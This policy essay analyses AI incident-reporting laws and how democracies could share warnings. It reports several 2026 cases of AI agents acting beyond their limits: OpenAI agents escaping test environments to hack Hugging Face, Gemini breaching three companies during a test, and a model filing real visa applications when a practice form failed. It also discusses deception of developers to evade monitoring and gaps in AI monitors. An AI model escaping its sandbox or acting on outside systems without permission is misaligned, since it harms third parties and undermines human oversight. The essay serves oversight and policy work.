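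*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates for the more serious of the two critical flaws. The PHP team opened its private advisory on 27 August and started work on a fix in September. The fix changed 390 files and was finished on 18 October, four days before its planned release. On 20 October an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool leaked online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The team brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

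Someone had probably learned of the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the fix was released. The first attackers may have learned of the flaws through a private leak or found them on their own. Whittaker nonetheless judged by the end of the month that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. The embargo held for nearly eight weeks, long enough for the team to finish a difficult fix, and failed shortly before the fix was released.

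The leak also led people to spread bad advice. The public got the severity roughly right, but the setting they most often recommended changing protected against only the less serious flaw. Daubois did not find the official advisory's preferred stopgap in any of the write-ups he read. Some website owners shut their sites down as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Anyone who holds a secret AI finding should prepare a short public notice, with instructions people can safely follow, in case the finding leaks.

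Security experts have long worried about giving governments details of unfixed software flaws. In October 2023, dozens of them signed an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act, warning that its 24-hour rule would give many government agencies a running list of vulnerable software. They feared that spies might use the list, criminals might steal it, and researchers might stop reporting flaws to companies that would have to pass them on. They wanted companies to report flaws to governments only once a fix was available.

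The EU kept the 24-hour rule, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already using, so there is less reason to keep them secret. The response team that first receives a report can also delay passing it to other countries for good security reasons. These safeguards help, but they depend on governments keeping their own hackers away from the reports, and outsiders cannot easily check that.

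China went further in September 2021, when it began requiring companies that make software and other network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The rules also forbid sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Two months later, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component in much of the world's software. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

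The rule gave Chinese officials earlier knowledge of flaws, and Chinese intelligence seems to get some of that information. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares its reports with bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022, Microsoft noted that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but nobody has publicly traced a large number of attacks to mandatory reports.

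Trust suffered in any case, and in August 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, the company restricted the early technical details it gave to some Chinese security companies. A company that must report to one government can thus lose access to warnings from others. An AI developer that found a dangerous capability would face the same suspicion if its government were known to use such findings for attacks.

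### Three alliances that already share warnings

Democracies already exchange cyber warnings in several groups, which make different trade-offs between size and depth.

| | Five Eyes joint advisories | EU network of response teams | Counter Ransomware Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five countries, sometimes joined by other allies | National teams of the 27 EU countries and the EU institutions' own team | 68 countries and organisations by October 2024, up from about 30 in 2021 |
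| What they share | Public technical warnings, with classified exchange behind them | Technical information on current incidents | Information on ransomware, policy and training |
| Speed | Days to weeks for a joint document | Often daily contact in an emergency | Yearly summits, with online platforms for faster exchange |
| Known results | Detailed public accounts of Russian and Chinese hacking | Joint tracking of large incidents such as Log4j | A joint statement against governments paying ransoms |

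The response to the Log4j flaw allows a rough comparison of speed. The flaw became widely known on 10 December 2021, and the EU's response teams later said they had been following it together from that day. The Five Eyes agencies published their joint advisory on 22 December, though several had already issued their own warnings. A joint public document takes longer because every agency has to agree on the text. An AI alliance that needs all its members to approve a warning should expect a similar wait, so a member should be able to send the first notice alone.

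The Five Eyes share more technical detail. In May 2023 they published a long technical description of Snake, a Russian spying tool, as the FBI announced that it had disabled the tool on infected computers in the United States. Later that month they exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered American infrastructure. Microsoft dated the group's activity to mid-2021, so even this alliance took about two years to warn the public. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from the time needed to detect the group and how much from secrecy.

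The Counter Ransomware Initiative has the widest membership but the least evidence of fast warnings. Its online platforms let members exchange data between summits, but there are no public figures on how quickly they do so. Its clearest achievement is a political agreement among dozens of governments that their own institutions should not pay ransoms. A smaller group, made up of police forces from about ten countries, worked together to disrupt LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, in February 2024.

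Only the EU's system legally requires countries to tell an affected neighbour, and that duty does not entitle them to information held by the United States. The Five Eyes rely on habit and long trust, which worked well for Britain when its officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels.

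## Getting reports from AI developers to their own governments

Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses from its American partner, and the American government knew because Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to tell it. Even with good channels to its allies, a government can't pass on what developers haven't told it. Several laws now require frontier developers to report incidents, but hardly any clearly applied when AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

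### What the laws require

| Rule | Start date | Who receives reports | What developers must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | August 2025 | EU AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for the first report |
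| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | State authorities | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

Article 55 covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including American companies that sell them in the EU. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

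Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, reporting "without undue delay" means within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model played a part. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

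California's law defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
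- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these can apply before any harm has happened. The report can be very short, but it has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Foreign governments are not on that list, so an ally would depend on the federal government to forward any report California received.

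New York and Illinois have chosen a shorter time limit, but some of the gain could be lost because of when the clock starts. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, her office said the law's 72-hour limit runs from when a company determines that an incident occurred. A company could delay that determination by continuing to investigate, much as a health ministry can by continuing to assess an outbreak.

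### How much reporting periods differ elsewhere

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar duties in the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own at the end of July 2026. The survey found 27 provisions that impose or recommend incident reporting, but only six set a specific deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, and a Brazilian rule for the courts allows 72. The other three are European, with deadlines of up to 15 days.

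The remaining provisions use words such as "promptly" or "timely", leave the period to future rules, or don't address timing. Schwab and colleagues argue that having a deadline matters more than its length, because without one a company can't be late. This slightly overstates the point, since a regulator can still punish an unreasonable delay under a phrase like "without undue delay". But the regulator then has to argue in every case about what was reasonable, and the company can usually point to an ongoing investigation.

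Designers of a reporting duty can use the survey's test, which requires a rule to state who receives the report, what triggers it, how long the company has and what happens if it doesn't report. Only three of the 27 provisions give both a deadline and a consequence, and two of those are in EU law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding duty in force for model developers to report serious incidents, though Australia's planned law would create one. For now, most members of a democratic alliance would have no reports from developers to share.

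The survey also found that each duty covers only what one company or agency can see of its own systems. No office in any of the twenty jurisdictions has the job of noticing when the same failure appears in several companies' models.

### Washington's demand and its voluntary practices

The United States has no federal law like these, but its government acted quickly in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model was being tested and was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and used it instead. The department processed none of the applications.

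According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) A few days later, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report these incidents.

The demand is broad, since the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It is also incomplete by the survey's test, because the task force made it before having a process for receiving reports, set no fixed time limit for "immediately", and has no statute that clearly supports the demand. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House may comply anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly took their cryptographic findings to Washington, although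 they might have done so without being told.

On 16 October, three federal bodies published more detailed advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. (NIST, the US standards institute, includes the government evaluator CAISI under a new name.)

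The best part of the document is its definition of a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has placed on the task, or human oversight of it. An event can qualify without a victim or any harm. It doesn't qualify if an attacker tricked the agent into acting, because the attacker instructed the agent. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

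A control incident is one in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, whether or not hacking is involved, while in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system or its data is the target. With this definition, Services Australia could have labelled OpenAI's email correctly on the first day.

The definition still leaves gaps. The word "significant" has no agreed scale, and the three agencies list severity scores as future work. Misuse by a human criminal falls outside the definition, as would the cryptographic weaknesses, assuming the models did what researchers had asked. The US government also has not settled how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists this and information sharing as future work.

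### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a technical report, notified the EU and let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigate. This was far more openness than in the Medicare case, but the law clearly required very little of it.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given how the law defines a reportable incident. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer, which counts only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.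 New York and Illinois will require faster reports from January, but they will use essentially the same definition.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Even that wording might have left room to argue about whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the narrower law, SB 53, was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already gone through an embarrassing disclosure, so it had little to lose from a rule requiring its competitors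 to do the same.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. It also says California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the state had no right to a report, so its officials had nothing to check.

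The EU did better, although its rule is also unclear. It is doubtful that the breach was a "serious incident" under the Act. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It could do this because the Act lets it demand documents from developers and test their models. A regulator with those powers can get more information after a thin first report, so the completeness of that report matters less.

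METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed to it, and an investigator who needs a company's consent can follow the evidence only as far as the company allows. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy institute GovAI, calls such investigations limited and voluntary. It says they produced concrete lessons about what should change, but their narrow scope left important questions unanswered.

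In the Gemini incident, an outside laboratory was running the test when Google's model hacked three companies. The state laws require the developer to report, but the developer may hear of such an event second-hand. Incidents can also occur in tests run by government evaluators. In July, Britain's AISI disclosed 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten of its own test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Whoever runs a test should therefore be required to tell the developer and the home government about an incident at the same time. Otherwise the tester and the developer can each assume that the other has told the government.

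The table shows how the rules would treat four events from 2026.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | No duty, according to state officials | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it | Control incident |
| Gemini hacks three companies during a test | Not clearly covered | Unclear | Probably a control incident |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Not clearly covered | Probably not a serious incident | Control incident |
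| Models find weaknesses in cryptography | Not an incident | Not an incident | Not a control incident |

GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies, victims and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws.

### Whether to wait for harm

A reporting rule based on harm has two advantages. Harm is fairly easy to prove, and a company can't complain that it had to report something trivial. The rule's weakness is that the amount of harm depends partly on luck. An AI agent that enters a statistics portal and one that enters a hospital's medication system may have escaped through the same failure of control, and the developer often can't see how much damage either one did.

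A trigger based on crossing a boundary avoids most of these problems. Governments could require developers to report whenever one of their agents takes an uninstructed action in an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. Developers can check this in their own records. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face, Gemini, visa form and Medicare cases. It would not cover human misuse or capability findings, which need separate triggers.

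GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. The evidence on volume favours the Forum. Many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). If companies had to send a separate report within 72 hours for each escape and each near miss, the reports would overwhelm a small government office.

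But voluntary reporting leaves the decision with the company that has the most reason to keep quiet. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Under the EU's Code, a near miss normally reaches the AI Office only if the developer decides that the event has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. By contrast, South Korea's guidance for financial companies calls for a report whenever an incident may occur, but it is not binding.

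A reasonable compromise would be for each developer to send the government a count of its near misses every three months, sorted by which control failed and what stopped the event from getting worse. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a channel for such reports already exists there. A near miss would need its own prompt report only if other organisations were probably exposed to the same flaw.

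GovAI also wants the rules to cover models in training, testing and internal use. This should not be controversial after 2026, since the Hugging Face, Gemini and visa incidents all happened during tests. A law that applies only once a product is on sale would miss the period in which developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards. The best counterargument is that researchers often try to make a model misbehave, and they might test less aggressively if they had to report every success to the government. California's definition deals with this by exempting deception in a test designed to provoke it. The exemption should end once the model reaches anything outside the test.

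### Deadlines and voluntary sharing

The Forum's warning about premature reports is a weak objection to the Code or SB 53, because neither requires a company to know the root cause when it first reports. The Code leaves the full account for the final report, and the four items California requires would fit in a single email.

The Forum's other warning is more original. It expects companies to share less with each other if sharing could create a legal duty to report. Suppose a developer tells its competitors about a strange result through the Forum's sharing agreement. If this counts as the moment when the developer "discovered" an incident, the legal deadline for reporting it starts to run. The companies that received the message may also wonder whether they have to report it too.

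Lawmakers can remove most of this risk by making the event itself trigger the duty to report. A developer whose agent has broken into an outside system would have to report the break-in whether or not it had told the Forum, and sharing a vague signal would create no new duty. Companies that only receive a message should not have to report it. Some risk remains, because a message to competitors is still proof of what a company knew on a certain date. Barring such messages as evidence would fix that, but then a company could warn its competitors in June and wait until September to tell the government without consequences. If a message describes an event that clearly meets the reporting threshold, the deadline for reporting should probably be counted from the date of the message.

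Relying on the Forum's channel in place of a legal duty would be unwise. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members implement and use the agreement. The Forum also told the NIST workshop in May that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

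### Evidence and independent investigation

Good reports depend on good records. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis and a written review before the system resumes work. GovAI would go further and have the law specify which data developers must preserve. The choice depends partly on cost, since OpenAI had to search around 50 petabytes of records to find its old incidents. A sensible rule would require full records of anything an agent does on the open internet and allow shorter retention for runs confined to the laboratory. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to keep their incident records for at least five years.

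GovAI also asks for more reliable attribution of agents' actions. A company that finds an intruder in its systems could then work out whose agent it was and whom to call. The federal practices address the same problem by advising developers to set up a channel where outsiders can report what an agent has done to them.

Time limits for reporting also depend on monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. If such a monitor misses a breakout, the time limit for reporting it doesn't start. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, according to CyberScoop. A reporting law could also start the time limit when the company should reasonably have noticed the breakout, so that weak monitoring doesn't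 give it longer to report.

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Critics quoted by CyberScoop complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research groups such as METR, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. The concern about capacity is reasonable, because METR also has a contract to advise the EU AI Office, so a developer and its regulator may both be relying on the same few experts. But an ordinary security firm may know very little about why a model left its test environment. A serious investigation needs both kinds of expertise, and a public body should appoint the team and decide what it can access.

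### Safe harbour, penalties and whistleblowers

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state had not required OpenAI to report the incident, and it sued after the company had published its own account. The lawsuit may be entirely justified, but lawyers at other companies will notice that being open about the incident did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit, and some will advise their clients to write less down.

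A safe harbour is meant to change that advice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI suggests pilots, which fits the evidence, since no government has yet tried such a scheme for frontier AI. Two Indian policy documents in Schwab and colleagues' survey also deliberately keep reporting separate from punishment, but neither is binding.

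Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days have usually been able to avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the regulator can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI developers could give the strongest protection to reports of near misses. For actual incidents, regulators would not use the report itself as evidence against the company, but they and the victims could still bring a case based on other evidence. The company would lose the protection if it reported late, left out important facts or destroyed records.

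The protection also has to apply abroad. An American promise would not stop the EU from fining a developer, or a foreign hospital from suing it. If companies expect the US government to forward their reports to governments that have made no such promise, they will be less candid. Allies that want candid reports should accept the same limits on how they use them.

Penalties for failing to report vary widely between jurisdictions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $200,000, far less than a lawsuit might cost it. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is large enough to influence a board's decision, but the EU can impose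 the fine only if someone discovers the failure to report.

Employees are often the only people who could tell the government, and California's protection for them is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices that an agent has broken out is not covered. The protection also covers only reports of catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53. Since the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, an employee who told the state about it could not have claimed that failing to report it was illegal.

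A better rule would protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors and outside testers, and cover reports of control incidents even where the company had no duty to report them. It should also specify which governments these people may warn. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. The EU AI Office opened an anonymous channel for insiders in November 2025, but SB 53 would not protect an engineer in San Francisco who used it.

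## Deciding which reports must go to allies, and who sends them

A home government that receives developers' reports has to decide which ones other countries need. If it forwards too few, an ally may first learn of a danger from the news. If it forwards everything, the ally's staff will soon stop reading carefully. The allies also have to agree on whether a warning should come from the home government or directly from the developer.

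### An eight-step test

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria that an official works through in order, with three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means countries mobilise a joint response. *Alert* means other countries receive information or help. *Discard* means no international response, although national authorities may still act.

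1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the official discards it. A doubtful case stays open while somebody investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Many laws exclude military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Has one of three emergencies happened? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Any of them means escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
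4. Does the incident share a cause with an earlier one? If so, and the two are close enough in time, the official adds up the harm from the whole group. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, the official escalates.
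6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Otherwise, harm spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. Has a contained incident left permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, the official escalates.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If both are true, the official sends an alert. If not, the official discards the case.

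On its own, the Medicare breach would probably have led to an alert at most, because the harm was minor, stayed in one country and was over before anyone noticed. But OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks later, within the 30-day window. If an official had decided that both break-ins had the same technical cause, confirmed harm in two countries would have been enough for escalation. Until September, however, only OpenAI knew about both.

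The sixth criterion sets no minimum for how severe the harm must be, so two trivial harms in two countries would trigger escalation. Level 4 harm also triggers escalation by itself, even if it stays in one country and no foreign government can do anything about it. But the test would probably exclude the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, since nobody is known to have used them and there was no accident to avert.

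Gomez and colleagues wrote the test to decide when countries should act together, which is a higher bar than deciding when one should alert another. Most of the useful messages in a warning system would probably be alerts.

### Ten incidents and three discards

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and to variants in which they changed a fact, such as the number of countries affected.

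| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Serious attack on several countries |
| Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate | Large combined harm across borders |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Deaths, and use of the models worldwide |
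| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Linked incidents with severe combined harm |
| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Little actual harm, but potentially severe |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Minor harm, but dangerous if repeated widely |
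| Police in India broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI had flagged the danger rather than caused it |

It isn't clear why Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin case. It would have escalated immediately if investigators had confirmed that AI helped produce the ricin, and even without confirmation, the written rule keeps doubtful cases open. It's even odder that they discarded another case for being military, since they propose no excluded domains and it would have been the most severe incident of the ten. They do raise the option of referring military cases to another body. The Canadian discard follows from the first criterion,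 but allies might still want to know that a developer's threshold for calling the police had failed.

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. They found three features of such rules that can cause officials to miss incidents, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* adds a fourth.

Reporting rules can miss serious incidents if they wait for confirmed harm, which the developer often can't see, or if they judge each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while all of them together would rate 4 or 5. Grouping incidents helps only if the links between them are found in time. Gomez and colleagues found that a slow series of incidents, like the Russian campaign, is split up whenever the next incident comes after the time window for grouping has closed.

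The EU Act's legal wording also causes trouble, because an official may have to decide within hours whether someone has infringed a legal duty meant to protect fundamental rights, a question that could take a court years to settle. The shorter paper also treats a continuing condition as if it were an event. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people a week show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. This harm has no starting date, and a model used worldwide always meets the criterion for crossing borders. Officials would have to keep the case escalated forever or learn to ignore it. It would be better to agree on a normal level and send a notice when the number jumps.

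The people who wrote the criteria can find unclear wording by walking through cases, but they can't measure how often the test would be right. They chose the cases partly to probe difficult areas, so the five escalations out of ten can't be used to estimate the share in an ordinary month. No independent panel had decided beforehand which cases deserved escalation, so an error rate can't be calculated. They also worked mostly from published accounts, without the pressure and confusion of the first day.

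No separate group applied the criteria to the same facts either, so nobody knows whether officials in Ottawa and Tokyo would agree. There is some reason to doubt it, because Gomez and colleagues explain the case of the Grok images differently in two passages. In one, they say it escalated because of the severity criterion. In the other, they report that neither the Grok case nor the chatbot case reached level 4 in any category, and that both escalated because the harm crossed borders. They recommend exercises with a wider group of participants, which would be a better test.

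### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a home government receives 500 reports a month, 10 of which are important abroad. A loose trigger catches 90% of the important reports and wrongly passes on 10% of the other 490. A strict trigger catches 70% and wrongly passes on 2%. These numbers are invented.

| Per month | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Important reports passed on | 9 | 7 |
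| Important reports missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 49 | About 10 |
| Total notices | 58 | About 17 |
| Share of notices that are important | 16% | 42% |

Even the strict trigger produces more false alarms than real warnings, because so few reports are important abroad. Switching to the loose trigger catches two more important reports but adds 39 false alarms, or about 20 for each extra important report. If ten allies each spend two hours on every false alarm, those 20 take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. That work is worth doing to learn of an agent still active in a hospital network, but hard to justify for a near miss that every developer has already guarded against.

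The bigger problem with the loose trigger is probably that staff give each notice less attention. Suppose they act properly on 90% of real warnings when the strict trigger sends them 17 notices a month, but on only 60% when the loose one sends 58. They would then act properly on 6.3 real warnings a month under the strict trigger and 5.4 under the loose one, even though the loose trigger catches more.

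Missing a warning generally does more harm than a false alarm when the danger is moving fast or the damage would be permanent. The trigger for reporting to allies should therefore be loose in those cases and stricter for near misses. Officials will be tempted to make it strict for everything, because allies notice every false alarm but notice a missed warning only if harm follows and someone traces it back. Regularly checking a sample of discarded reports would show how many important ones the trigger misses.

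Adding an alert tier makes the choice between the strict and loose triggers less stark. If everything that passes the strict trigger also passes the loose one, the home government can send those 17 notices as urgent messages that wake a duty officer and put the other 41 in a twice-weekly bulletin. The bulletin would include the two important reports that the strict trigger missed. They would arrive a few days late, which could be serious, and one important report would still get lost. Officials might also use the bulletin to bury embarrassing news, so a receiving government should be able to demand an urgent answer about any item in it.

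### Events that always require a notice

Allies could agree to always send a notice for a few kinds of events, as health ministries must for a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues call the list of such diseases the clearest precedent for their own three emergencies. A duty officer can apply a short list at any hour without a meeting. An automatic notice is also less awkward diplomatically, because the sender isn't accusing anyone or admitting that the situation is grave.

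These are reasonable candidates:

| Event | Why allies should always hear of it |
|---|---|
| An agent enters a non-public system abroad without instructions or permission | The affected country may need to repair its system |
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights, and nobody has confirmed containment | The thief can run the copy in any country, and the developer can't recall it |
| A developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system | The system may be running on computers abroad, and there may be little time |
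| A model gives someone expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction | The user or the target may be in another country, and deaths are irreversible |
| A home government tells its agencies to disconnect or replace something because of an AI danger | It has already judged the danger to be real, and its allies may use the same software |

The entries on weights, shutdown and weapons come from Gomez and colleagues, and the last borrows the idea behind Europe's nuclear warning system. The first entry covers only non-public systems, to keep the number of reports down. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and September, most of it public. Allies don't need an urgent message about each site, but failed break-ins and heavy probing belong in the bulletin.

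People can argue about a list's entries, since what counts as "expert-level" is a matter of opinion. A list also goes out of date, as the old health regulations had by the time of SARS. Case-by-case judgment can deal with something new, but it is slower and easier to distort when the news is embarrassing. The list should therefore cover only the clearest emergencies, with a general test for everything else. Gomez and colleagues suggest updating their list of emergencies over time and point to the EU's commitment to review its banned AI practices every year.

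### Who should send the notice

The developer can report to its home government and let officials there tell the allies, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses. This adds at least one office to the chain, but the message should arrive at a staffed focal point where people know the sender. The home government can also add intelligence and combine reports from several developers. This route is legally simpler for the company, which deals with one authority under rules it understands.

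This arrangement is weak because the affected ally depends on the home government's goodwill. The home government may hold back a report to protect an important company or to give its own spies time to use a flaw, or it may simply be slow. The ally can't tell which, because it doesn't know there is a report.

A direct notice removes that dependence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's email to Services Australia named an affected statistics page and explained that the model had needed no account or password. Those details let the agency start checking, and an official relaying the message might well have cut them. The delay that followed came from which address the email went to and how it was sorted, so a message relayed from Washington to the same inbox would have been delayed too.

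A company takes more legal risk by notifying a foreign government directly, because it is giving evidence to a government that may prosecute it. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how criminal and privacy law might apply to access by an AI system. But avoiding the foreign government gives the company little protection, since the affected country may have its own reporting law, as Australia plans to. Diplomatically, a direct notice puts a small country in a negotiation with a very large company, and the home government may be annoyed to learn from an ally what its own developer did.

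To notify a government directly, a company must also know which one to contact. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, describes three months of activity aimed at a system that belongs to no single country. The 55 websites Smalley reported included that of another international organisation, the International Energy Agency. International organisations should have their own contact points, and a reporting hub could keep a list of them.

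When an incident has a known victim, the developer should send the same short message to the focal points in its home country and the affected country at the same time, with a shared reference number so that nobody counts the event twice. If the home government takes two days to add its own assessment, the affected organisation doesn't have to wait for it. Allied laws should accept this one message as meeting the duty to report in both countries. OpenAI has said it will work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such events, so a trial between Australia and the United States would be a sensible start.

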